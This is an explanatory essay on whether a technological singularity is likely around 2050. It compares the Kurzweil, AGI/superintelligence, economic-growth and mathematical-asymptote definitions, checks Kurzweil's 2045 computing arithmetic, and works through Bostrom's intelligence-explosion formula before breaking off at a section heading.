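# Is a technological singularity around 2050 likely? The Kurzweil, AGI and vertical-asymptote definitions compared

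## What people mean by a technological singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), advances so fast or so far that human life afterwards bears little resemblance to human life before. People have predicted one since the 1960s, and several of the best-known predictions give a date before 2050. Whether a singularity is likely around 2050 depends on what counts as one, because people use the word for at least four different events. One of these could happen in the 2030s even if another never happens.

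### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down. The function 1/x, for example, has no value at x = 0 and grows without limit as a positive x shrinks towards it. The first known use of the word for the course of technology is in Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of one mathematician by another. Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and changing ways of life, which gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", a point past which human affairs could not go on in any familiar form. This is the obituary's only sentence on the subject, and it doesn't mention a date or intelligent machines. Ulam was summarising the conversation and did not record which of them had chosen the word, but Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*,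 presents the sentence as something von Neumann said.

The statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make. Good thought that human survival depended on building one early, and he expected it to rely on vast artificial neural circuitry. He never used the word "singularity" for this, as Danaylov points out.

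Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. In *Omni* magazine in January 1983, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and he compared the transition to the center of a black hole, which nobody can see into from outside. He made the full case in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: a computer might "wake up", a large network might do so, the link between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself. The first three depend largely on better hardware, which had improved along a steady curve for decades. Vinge forecast from that trend that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years, and wrote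 that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity. He read Ulam's sentence as a remark about ordinary progress, which he thought would only bring a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbs. He also described what would happen if the singularity never came. At a workshop in 1992, a minority of participants had argued that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed. The computers of the day might then be ten billion times too weak to match a brain. If the minority were right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever wake up. Hardware did not level off on that schedule. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, estimated that supercomputer speed grew 82% a year from 2007 to 2016, but added that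 speed does not easily translate into intelligence.

In 2026, some technology executives began saying that the singularity had arrived. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk agreed. Two months earlier, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had placed humanity only in its "foothills". Shivam observes in *AI singularity explained* that the three share a vocabulary but take different positions. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the term. He went through several rival meanings and argued that the world had not met any of them.

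The meaning of "singularity" can be unclear even within a single speech. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, lectured at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) says he described the singularity as AI development outpacing human control. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the singularity is here" and focuses on a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up discovery and the discoveries make still better AI possible. Loss of control and faster science could each occur without the other.

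### Four definitions

Most forecasts that use the word rest on one of these:

- For the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the singularity is the time when people merge with their machines and so multiply their own intelligence, which he expects around 2045.
- In the AGI sense, which many readers connect with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it is the arrival of AI as capable as people, and then of AI far more capable than people.
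- For the economist William Nordhaus, it is the time when economic growth passes 20% a year.
- In the mathematical sense, it is a finite date at which some measured quantity goes to infinity.

Kurzweil's definition and the AGI definition concern intelligence, while Nordhaus's definition and the mathematical one concern how fast a quantity grows. Everyday talk of "exponential" progress obscures differences between kinds of growth that greatly affect the predicted date.

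### Three ways to grow

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at that rate. For modest rates, the doubling time in years is about 70 divided by the growth rate, so an economy growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, and one growing at 7% doubles in about 10. At 20%, it doubles in just under four years.

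Clark's lecture, for example, drew on an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists in which US output rises from $30.77 trillion to roughly $44 trillion by 2030. Over four years, that is growth of about 9% a year, fast enough to double the economy in eight years. Asianet Newsable calls the scenario "singularity-esque", but its growth rate is less than half of Nordhaus's 20%.

Exponential growth has a constant growth rate, so every doubling takes the same time. In doubly exponential growth, the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Hyperbolic growth is faster still, and in the simplest case each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The table shows one quantity of each kind, all starting at 1 and taking ten years to double for the first time.

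| Year | Exponential | Doubly exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 8 |
| 18.75 | 3.7 | 6.4 | 16 |
| 20 | 4 | 8 | infinite |
| 30 | 8 | 128 | no value |
| 40 | 16 | 32,768 | no value |

The exponential column grows at about 7% a year throughout, so no date in it stands out. Someone living in year 40 would see the same pattern as someone living in year 10, with every value larger by the same factor.

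In the doubly exponential column, the growth rate doubles every decade, from about 5% a year at the start to 10% after ten years and 21% after twenty. By year 40 the quantity has grown more than 32,000-fold, but it is finite then and at every later date. A forecaster can pick out a year on such a curve only by choosing a threshold, such as growth of 20% a year, and finding when the curve reaches it. Nordhaus's economic model behaves like this in its fast-growing case.

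The doublings in the hyperbolic column take 10 years, then 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on. They end at years 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and each new doubling covers half of the time that remains before year 20. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 20 years, and at year 20 the curve has no finite value. That date is the curve's vertical asymptote, and it follows from the curve itself, so no one has to choose a threshold.

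Ever-shorter doublings lead to an asymptote only if they shorten fast enough for their total length to stay finite. The doublings in the middle column shrink from 10 years to 5.8, 4.2, 3.2 and 2.6, but too slowly, so their sum eventually passes any fixed date. At year 15 the two accelerating curves stand at 3.6 and 4, so an observer with data only up to then and ordinary measurement error would struggle to tell which one the world was on.

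Vinge's essay shows how easily the curves can be confused. He called the coming change "an exponential runaway", yet he also expected superhuman minds to create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". A plain exponential doubles at constant intervals. Generations that arrive at ever-shorter intervals may follow the doubly exponential curve or the hyperbola, depending on how quickly the intervals shrink and how much each generation improves on the last. Vinge gave no equation to show which curve he meant.

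### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people do. This definition leaves open whether "people" means average workers or the best specialists, and whether the work includes running a laboratory or only writing up its results. Forecasters therefore have to choose a threshold, and that choice can change the predicted date by decades. According to Shivam, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that he believed AGI had effectively arrived. Many researchers use a stricter test and place AGI well into the future.

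Superintelligence is a higher standard than AGI. Bostrom's 1997 definition, which Nordhaus and Danaylov both quote, is an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. An AI that matched a competent professional at every desk job would be an AGI on most definitions, but it would fall far short of superintelligence. Under Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence could be a single computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious.

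Vinge distinguished between weak and strong superhuman intelligence, which helps show how far apart AGI and superintelligence might be. A mind of human quality that ran a million times faster than a human brain would be weakly superhuman. Strong superhumanity would take more than speed. To illustrate this, he asked whether a dog's mind running very fast would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog. On this view, AGI with enough computing power might yield the weak kind quite soon, while the strong kind would need some further advance in how the mind works.

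In an intelligence explosion, AI systems design better AI systems, and capability escalates rapidly as a result. This process could carry AI from one level to the other. In Good's 1965 account, it begins once a machine far surpasses every human at every kind of intellectual work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) starts from the automation of AI research and development, and describes an explosion that compresses years of advances into months or less. A system could in principle do that research without being able to do all other intellectual work, so this kind of explosion might begin before AGI on a strict definition. AGI could also arrive without an explosion following, because each further improvement proves harder than the last.

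Shivam reports that in July 2026 Bostrom saw only "first stirrings" of the process, because AI systems still lacked continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience while in use.

### What a median date says

Forecasters usually give a median date for AGI and similar events, meaning the date by which they think the event has a 50% chance of happening. *Чаках това през целия си живот*, a Bulgarian news report from Vesti.bg, cites an older survey in which 2,778 specialists gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at every task by 2047.

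A median of 2047 leaves a 50% chance that the event comes later or never, and 2047 need not be the most likely single year. The median also doesn't show how sure a forecaster is. Suppose one forecaster gives the event a 10% chance by 2040, 50% by 2047 and 90% by 2055. Another gives it 35% by 2035, 50% by 2047 and only 60% by 2100. Both have a median of 2047, but the second thinks the event is much more likely by 2035 and also sees a 40% chance that it won't happen this century.

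In ordinary English, "likely by 2050" means a better than even chance, and so does a median forecast date before 2050. That chance could be barely above one half, or it could be 65 or 70%. The median also applies only to the event in the question. We can't use a median date for AI that beats people at every task as a date for economic growth of 20% a year, or for people merging with machines.

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which amounts to a median date before 2001. The century ended without one, but a forecast only a little above 50% should fail almost half the time. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived outside a range ending in 2030. If it hasn't arrived by then, that will count more heavily against his forecast than the missed date counts against Good's.

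## Kurzweil's definition and the date 2045

The best-known date for a singularity, 2045, comes from Ray Kurzweil, who invented a reading machine for blind people in the 1970s and later worked on AI at Google. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) defines the singularity as a future period when technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". That much could also describe the industrial revolution, but Kurzweil more specifically predicted that humans will merge with machines, after which there will be no distinction between the two.

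In the 2005 version, the merger happens inside the body, where billions of nanobots, robots about the size of a blood cell, enter the brain's capillaries and exchange signals with its neurons. The biological part of a person's intelligence stays roughly fixed while the machine part at least doubles in power each year, so the machine part eventually does most of the thinking. Kurzweil insists that the result is still human because the machines come from human civilization.

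Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity more strictly in *A singularity q + a*, which he wrote around the book's release. He called human-level AI, nanobots and even an "intimate merger" of people and technology "just the precursor". The singularity itself comes when technical progress is too fast for unenhanced people to follow. He dated it to 2045 and predicted that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

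Only the billionfold ratio is precise enough to give a specific year for the singularity. A merger could happen gradually over decades, and people could lose track of progress in one field long before another.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases the date on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, "the inherent acceleration of the rate of evolution", and he treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He argues that engineers use each generation of technology to build the next, so every improvement speeds up later work. His example in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) is the computer. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, while later engineers use workstations that work out many of the details of the next design.

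A loop like this produces exponential growth. If W is the computing power that a dollar buys and k is its growth rate, then dW/dt = kW, with k constant. Kurzweil adds another loop. As computing gets cheaper, people find more uses for it and put more money into improving it. The computer industry of the 1940s was a handful of projects, and by 2005 its revenue had passed $1 trillion a year. So k rises as well, and if k rises exponentially with time, W follows a doubly exponential curve. (It would have a vertical asymptote if k rose in proportion to W itself.)

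In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that growth would remain finite, although it would look "essentially vertical" to unenhanced people. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he called the word "singularity" a metaphor for people's inability to comprehend the change. In the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near*, he put the ceiling at about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second, the capacity of the whole universe, and called even the higher estimates "decidedly finite". *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, explains the name by a function that has "shot off toward infinity", but the curve he draws stays finite.

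In Kurzweil's models of the law, the rate of "paradigm shifts", or changes in basic technical approach, doubles every decade, while the power of information technology doubles about every year. From the slower doubling, he concludes that the twenty-first century will bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. The total is about 20,000 if each decade is counted at the rate it reaches by its end, and closer to 15,000 if the rate rises smoothly.

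Kurzweil's evidence for the slower trend is a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. It plots the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago the milestone occurred. The first gap is two billion years, and the gap between the personal computer and the Web is fourteen years. On logarithmic scales the points fall close to a straight line. To answer the charge that he picked the milestones himself, he plotted fifteen lists, most of them by other people, and found the same line.

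This is weaker evidence than it looks. All the lists come from recent authors, who know the last few centuries in far more detail than the distant past. A scholar in 1700 might well have found that milestones became more frequent towards 1700. The date of 2045 depends on data on the price of computing, which don't have this problem.

### The 2045 calculation

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument for the date. With Kurzweil's estimate for a single brain added, it runs as follows:

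1. A human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Rounding the population up to ten billion, all living brains together do about 10²⁶.
2. The world spent more than $100 billion a year on computation in 2005, and will spend $1 trillion a year by 2030. That is enough for a billion computers at $1,000 each.
3. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second. A billion such computers provide 10²⁶, so each year's new machines will match all living human brains.
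4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. A billion such computers provide 10³⁵, which is a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

The result matches the billionfold ratio Kurzweil states in *A singularity q + a*. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), a Letters from Prometheus blog post on the book's twentieth anniversary, also arrives at 10²⁶ and 10³⁵.

The intermediate figures fit less well. AI Impacts gives a range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ for the machines of the early 2030s, but the multiplication yields only the bottom of that range. In the question-and-answer piece, Kurzweil expected $1,000 in 2030 to buy 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a thousand times the power of a brain and a hundred times the figure in step 3.

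Even from that more generous starting point, the calculation requires computing power per dollar to grow faster than the yearly doubling Kurzweil usually cites. Getting from 10¹⁹ in 2030 to 10²⁶ in 2045 takes about 23 doublings in fifteen years, or one every eight months. With yearly doubling, the ratio would be about three million in 2045 and would reach a billion around 2053. The 2045 date therefore depends on the growth rate rising.

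AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil compares the machines produced in a year with all existing brains, rather than all machines with all brains, though this matters little if hardware lasts only a few years. It adds that he lists advantages machines have over brains, such as accuracy, without showing that machines are better overall. The most serious gap in his argument concerns software. A computer with the raw capacity of a brain isn't intelligent until somebody writes or trains the right program, and Kurzweil himself calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient". He argues that software will arrive in time because knowledge of the brain is also growing exponentially, but AI Impacts notes that he never measures that progress in years or compares it with the progress of hardware.

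### Human-level AI in 2029, the singularity in 2045

Kurzweil treats human-level AI as a separate event that comes before the singularity. Since 1999 he has predicted that by 2029 a machine will pass the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. He has a bet on this with Mitch Kapor, and he considers its rules much harder to satisfy than those of most versions of the test.

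Kurzweil's test for 2029 is demanding. A machine that answered every mathematical question instantly would reveal that it wasn't human, so it would have to hide some of its abilities to pass. He therefore expects an AI that can pass to be far beyond the best humans in most fields. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* reports that he also gives 2029 as the date for AGI. On the jacket of the 2024 book's British edition, the publisher places superintelligence in the 2030s, years before the singularity.

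The arrival of AGI would not make Kurzweil right about the singularity. His forecast for 2045 would still be wrong if AI passed every test in 2029, as he forecast, but nobody ever connected a brain to it.

The two books differ on what happens in 2045 and on how quickly computing improves.

| | *The Singularity Is Near* and its Q&A (2005) | *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| AI passes the Turing test | By the end of the 2020s | By 2029 |
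| Singularity | 2045 | Around 2045 |
| Scale of the change | A year's new machine intelligence is a billion times all human intelligence in 2005 | People extend their own minds "many millions-fold" |
| Doubling time of computing per dollar | About one year | About sixteen months |

In the 2024 version, people connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to layers of simulated neurons in the cloud. Kurzweil expects these links to start in the 2030s. The machine part would at first have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and millions of times by 2045.

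Kurzweil changed his 2005 claim in stages. In an interview quoted in *Ray Kurzweil's predictions*, he said that people would multiply their "effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with AI. This measured how far people would extend their own minds, whereas the 2005 ratio compared a year's output of machines with all human brains. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*, recorded before the 2024 book, he put the increase at "many millions fold". He kept the date at 2045 throughout, even though he had changed both the number and what it measured.

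### Why a billion?

Kurzweil calculates that from the early 2030s, the machines produced each year will match all human brains combined. He doesn't call that the singularity, because he thinks the expansion of intelligence will not yet be profound enough. AI Impacts finds this puzzling, since it is unclear why the disruption should wait for a further billionfold increase if one year's machines already equal all of humanity. Letters from Prometheus notes that Kurzweil never explains why he chose a billion over a million or a trillion.

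The date depends heavily on the choice of threshold. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, so at one doubling a year, a threshold of a million would move the singularity from 2045 to about 2035, and a threshold of a trillion would move it to about 2055. The estimate of the brain's computing power has a similar effect. Kurzweil uses 10¹⁶ calculations per second for a simulation that reproduces what the brain does, but says that simulating the detailed behaviour inside each neuron would take 10¹⁹. If intelligence needed that detail, the singularity would come about ten years later. Some of the estimates he cites are a hundred times lower than his own, which would make it six or seven years earlier.

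All forecasts have uncertain inputs, and an error of a decade over forty years would be acceptable. The threshold is a different kind of problem, because the curve passes smoothly through a million, a billion and a trillion, and no measurement could show that a billion is the right number.

Kurzweil often gives the impression that the curve has a turning point. In 2005 he wrote that technology was reaching "the knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon turns explosive. In 2024 he wrote that the sharply steepening part had begun in the early 2020s. But the apparent knee depends only on the scale of the vertical axis, and redrawing the chart to end ten years later moves the knee ten years later too.

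In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, More and Kurzweil discuss a definition that avoids this difficulty by treating the singularity as the horizon beyond which people can't foresee events. This horizon need not have a fixed date. As progress speeds up, people can foresee fewer years ahead, but the horizon still moves forward as they approach it. This definition fits a smooth curve much better than a single year does, but it leaves nothing to forecast for 2045.

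### The price of computing since 2005

We can now check half of the forty-year forecast. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power, after inflation, as when the 2005 book came out. That works out to one doubling every sixteen months. But one doubling a year would have multiplied computing power per dollar by about 260,000 between 2005 and 2023, and Kurzweil expected doublings to become even more frequent than that.

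*Letters from Prometheus* compares the forecast with Kurzweil's own table of the best machines. The forecast was that $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2023, roughly the computing power of one human brain, but it bought about a hundredth of that.

Other Kurzweil forecasts have the same bias. In a 2009 interview for the Computer History Museum (2013), he said that computers would become another billion times more powerful over the next 25 years. Doubling every sixteen months for that long gives a factor of about 440,000. Crooked Timber's *Singularity draft review* (2005) used a more cautious doubling time of two years. Over the forty years to 2045, that implies a millionfold gain, compared with about a billionfold for doubling every sixteen months and a trillionfold for doubling every year.

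The shortfall greatly changes the original calculation. Suppose that $1,000 bought 10¹⁴ calculations per second in 2023 and that this figure keeps doubling every sixteen months. A trillion dollars of new machines each year would then match the computing capacity of all human brains around 2036, only a few years late. The machines bought in 2045 would have about a hundred times that capacity, and the billionfold ratio would arrive around 2076. Spending ten times as much each year would bring that date forward by only four or five years, because a tenfold increase equals little more than three doublings.

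Letters from Prometheus calls even this too optimistic and estimates that $1,000 in 2045 will probably buy between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ calculations per second. At that price, a trillion dollars' worth of machines would have between 1% and 10% of the computing power of all human brains combined.

This error affects the 2029 forecast less. A laboratory training an AI system can buy more hardware, and by Kurzweil's figures a Google Cloud machine in 2023 could already carry out 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, thousands of times his estimate for a brain. The 2024 version of the singularity is also easier to reach than the 2005 one. Extending one mind a millionfold takes about 10²² calculations per second, and on the sixteen-month trend that much computing would cost about $1 million in 2045. Most people couldn't afford that, but some could. Connecting the hardware to a brain would be harder, and cheap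 computing doesn't by itself solve that problem.

In an interview with the NZ Herald, Kurzweil still argued for 2045 by citing the trend line on his chart of computing power per dollar. That line is real and covers about 85 years, but it no longer leads to the quantity he originally used to choose the date.

His wider record shows a similar pattern. By his own count, 86% of his 147 predictions since the 1990s have proved accurate. Volunteers from the online forum LessWrong were less generous, according to Letters from Prometheus. They judged 42% of 172 predictions for 2009 true and 46% false, with the rest too vague to assess. Of 105 predictions for 2019, they judged 24% true and 67% false. Many of the failed 2009 predictions had come true by 2020, so he was often right about the direction but too early with the date. This somewhat supports his general picture but counts against trusting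 a specific year.

### Does the growth level off?

Kurzweil used the physicist Theodore Modis's work on historical milestones as evidence in 2005, but Modis argues that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential. He says real growth follows a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first, then slows and flattens as it approaches a ceiling. When a logistic process has reached 1% of its ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by only 1%, so an observer would see almost no sign of the coming slowdown. On this view, a process that has reached its apparent knee can grow perhaps another hundredfold, not the trillions-fold that Kurzweil expects.

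Kurzweil illustrates exponential growth with a parable about lily pads on a lake. The pads cover less than 1% of the lake and double every few days. The owner goes on holiday, and seven doublings later the pads have covered the lake and killed his fish. Kurzweil tells the story as a warning about how suddenly growth arrives, but the pads also run out of room after growing by a factor of 128.

Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off, but argues that another then takes over. Electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, then to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and the price of computing kept falling throughout. He sees Moore's law, the observation that transistors keep shrinking, as only the latest part of a trend that goes back at least to the 1880s. In his view, physics sets the final limit, which is far above what the singularity requires.

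The record on the price of computing so far favours Kurzweil, because the trend has survived several changes of technology and so is more than the early part of one logistic curve. That doesn't guarantee it will survive the next change. In 2005 he expected carbon nanotube circuits to succeed silicon, but the leader in his own table for 2023, Google's TPU v5e, is still a silicon chip. The doubling time he reports has also become longer since 2005. These two facts don't show that a ceiling is near, but together they count against the rising growth rate that the 2045 calculation needs.

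The law looks weaker outside computing. Kurzweil applies it to technology in general and even to the size of the economy. Letters from Prometheus uses US productivity as a broad measure of technical progress, and finds that it grew by 112% between 1950 and 1984 but by only 73% between 1985 and 2019. If all technology were accelerating, productivity should have grown faster in the later period.

### Does understanding keep up with hardware?

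Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen focused his objection on software, arguing that understanding gets harder as it advances. Each discovery about the brain reveals more detail to explain, so each further step takes more effort, and exponential growth in computers doesn't produce exponential growth in insight. The neuroscientist David Linden made the related complaint that Kurzweil confuses collecting data about the brain with understanding it.

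Kurzweil had answered this before Allen wrote, in chapter 4 of *The Singularity Is Near*. He argues that the brain's design can't be hopelessly complex, because it has to fit in the genome. After compression, the human genome holds only 30 to 100 million bytes of unique information, and about half of that describes the brain. An adult brain contains roughly a billion times more information, but most of the difference comes from learning and repetition. For example, the genome describes the basic wiring of the cerebellum once, and the growing brain repeats it billions of times. Kurzweil adds that a model of a whole brain region is often simpler than a model of one of its neurons, just as a few formulas can describe a circuit that multiplies numbers without describing the physics of its transistors.

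The genome argument limits the length of the brain's basic description, but it is little guide to how hard that description is to work out. A short program can behave in ways that take years to understand, and the genome relies on the chemistry of living cells, which it doesn't have to encode. In 2005 Kurzweil also gave a timetable for this research, calling it conservative to expect effective models of the entire brain by the mid-2020s.

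In the 2024 book, Kurzweil credits new algorithms and very large amounts of data for AI's recent breakthroughs, including the language models that write essays and computer code. Engineers built those systems without a complete model of the brain, so Allen's objection now has less force against the forecast for 2029. It has more force against the forecast for 2045, which involves linking the neocortex to simulated neurons in a way that extends a person's thinking. To do that, engineers need to know what the brain's own signals mean, and larger data centers alone can't supply that knowledge.

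## Bostrom's definition, from human-level AI to superintelligence

The AGI sense of "singularity" doesn't require connecting a brain to a machine. Popular accounts associate it with Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* (2020), for example, credits Kurzweil with popularising the idea of superintelligent machines and Bostrom with making the subject respectable. Bostrom's writings only partly support this association, because he never defined the singularity as AGI and later stopped using the word.

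### Bostrom's doubts about the word

In his 1998 contribution to *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity*, Bostrom complained that people were using the word "singularity" for three separate claims. "Verticality" is the claim that technological progress will at some point become extremely fast. "Superintelligence" is the claim that someone will create minds greater than human ones, and "Unpredictability" is the claim that nobody can know what the world will be like afterwards. Vinge seemed to believe all three. Bostrom asked what people should say if the first two claims came true but the results were predictable. They could say that there had been no singularity, or that there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature.

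Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition. If nobody could foresee anything about the world after a singularity, nobody would have a reason to steer towards a good one. He also thought some things were foreseeable. A superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake, so those values would help predict what it did.

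Five years later, in the *Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom (2003) described the singularity as a hypothetical point when technology develops so rapidly that "the progress-curve becomes nearly vertical". The world might then change almost beyond recognition within months, days or even hours. He thought the most likely cause was some form of "rapidly self-enhancing greater-than-human intelligence". He presented this as a conjecture of "some thinkers", and again treated unpredictability as a separate claim needing its own argument. Bostrom doesn't mention human-level AI in this definition, and its nearly vertical curve stays finite, as Kurzweil's does.

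Bostrom (2014) gave up the word "singularity" in *Superintelligence*, his best-known book, writing that people had used it "confusedly in many disparate senses" and that it had acquired an almost religious air of techno-utopianism. He preferred "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence". He also distanced himself from arguments like Kurzweil's, writing that the case for a revolution in machine intelligence "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises".

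The book has separate thresholds for human-level AI and superintelligence. Human-level machine intelligence can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. This is a fairly low bar for AGI, since it doesn't require competence in every profession or performance equal to the best specialists. For superintelligence, Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, had kept his 1997 standard of beating the best minds in "practically every field", but the definition that Wilks (2019) quotes from the book requires this only in many fields. Wilks adds that Bostrom concedes the definition is vague.

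Other writers have merged these stages. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* opens by equating the singularity with the expected creation of AGI, although its fuller definition requires AIs "comprehensively more intelligent than humans". More and Kurzweil discuss a version they credit to the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which superintelligence immediately follows human-level AI. *Review of Superintelligence* (2016) treats "the singularity" as the back story of Bostrom's book, even though Bostrom set the word aside in the book's first few pages.

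Using "singularity" to mean AGI is therefore later shorthand, and Bostrom never defined it that way. The shorthand is tempting because he thinks superintelligence would probably follow human-level AI fairly soon. He compares progress to a train that won't necessarily stop at "Humanville Station" and is "likely to swoosh right by". If he is right, a date for AGI is also a rough date for superintelligence, but otherwise the two could be decades apart.

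### How fast the transition could be

Salamon and Bostrom (2011), in *The Intelligence Explosion*, described a chain of events in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than the whole of biological humanity. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave a formula for the speed of that change:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain requires. At first, nearly all the effort comes from human researchers. As the AI gets better at research, it contributes more of the effort, and each improvement then adds to the effort behind the next one.

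*Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to this part of the book, lists Bostrom's three speeds for the transition: slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). A slow transition would give governments time to respond and to correct their mistakes. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that larger jumps between one AI system and the next would remove that chance, because society couldn't learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate power.

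The speed of the transition to superintelligence matters more for a forecast about 2050 if human-level AI arrives shortly before then. If human-level AI came in 2035, even a fifteen-year transition would bring superintelligence by 2050, but if it came in 2048, the transition would have to take two years or less.

Bostrom thought a moderate or fast transition more likely than a slow one. One commenter on *Superintelligence 6* found his case weak. Bostrom's main reasons for expecting low resistance were "overhangs", meaning stocks of computing power or written knowledge that a new AI could quickly put to use. The commenter replied that these are one-off gains and that developers had probably used most of them already. If so, the argument for speed depends on a huge increase in effort.

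### A worked example

Bostrom illustrates the formula with a case in which effort grows with capability. The following numbers reproduce his result.

Suppose that human researchers, working at a constant level of effort, have been doubling an AI's capability every 18 months. The AI then becomes good enough to contribute as much effort as all of them together. Call its capability at that moment 1 and the human effort 1, and let the AI's own effort equal its capability. Total effort is then 1 + I, where I is capability. Bostrom also assumes that resistance falls in inverse proportion to capability, so that a system twice as capable is half as hard to improve by a given amount. This gives

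dI/dt = k × (1 + I) × I

where k is about 3.9% a month, the rate that produces an 18-month doubling with human effort alone.

When the AI joins in, effort doubles, so the growth rate doubles too. Capability would then double in nine months if effort stayed constant, but effort keeps rising, so it doubles in seven and a half. The next doubling takes less than five months and the one after that less than three. The formula gives an infinite value 18 months after the AI joins in, so all the remaining doublings happen before then.

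The result depends on what happens to resistance. All three cases in the table start with the same effort and resistance, and in each the AI's effort equals its capability.

| Capability reached | Resistance falls as capability rises | Resistance stays constant | Resistance rises with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 months | 10.5 months | 15 months |
| 4 | 12 months | 2 years | 4.5 years |
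| 8 | 15 months | 3.3 years | 12 years |
| 16 | 16 months | 4.6 years | 28 years |
| 1,000 | 18 months | 13 years | 2,100 years |

The AI improves itself in every column, yet the time it takes to become a thousand times as capable ranges from a year and a half to two thousand years. Self-improvement isn't enough for an explosion, which also depends on whether improvements get harder to find, and how quickly.

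The philosopher Toby Ord gives a general rule for such cases, in which the rate of improvement is proportional to capability raised to some power. A power above one gives a hyperbola with a vertical asymptote, a power of one gives exponential growth, a power between zero and one gives slower growth, and a power of zero gives a straight line. Once capability is large, the three columns of the table behave like powers of two, one and zero.

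*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to one of Bostrom's critics, quotes his remark that the curve has "a positive singularity at t = 18 months". Bostrom didn't offer this as a forecast. He immediately added that the assumption about resistance would fail as the system approached the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner. He gave up "singularity" as a name for his subject but still used the word in its strict mathematical sense.

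It is also unclear what "a thousand times as capable" would mean in practice. Bostrom wrote that if somebody told us a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. MIRI replies that predictions about a vague quantity can still be useful. A merchant in ancient Sumer might have guessed that writing would make "society's knowledge level" rise faster and faster, and he would have been broadly right without being able to measure it. But predicting a date requires more precision, because the date depends heavily on the details, as the table shows.

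### Chalmers's argument

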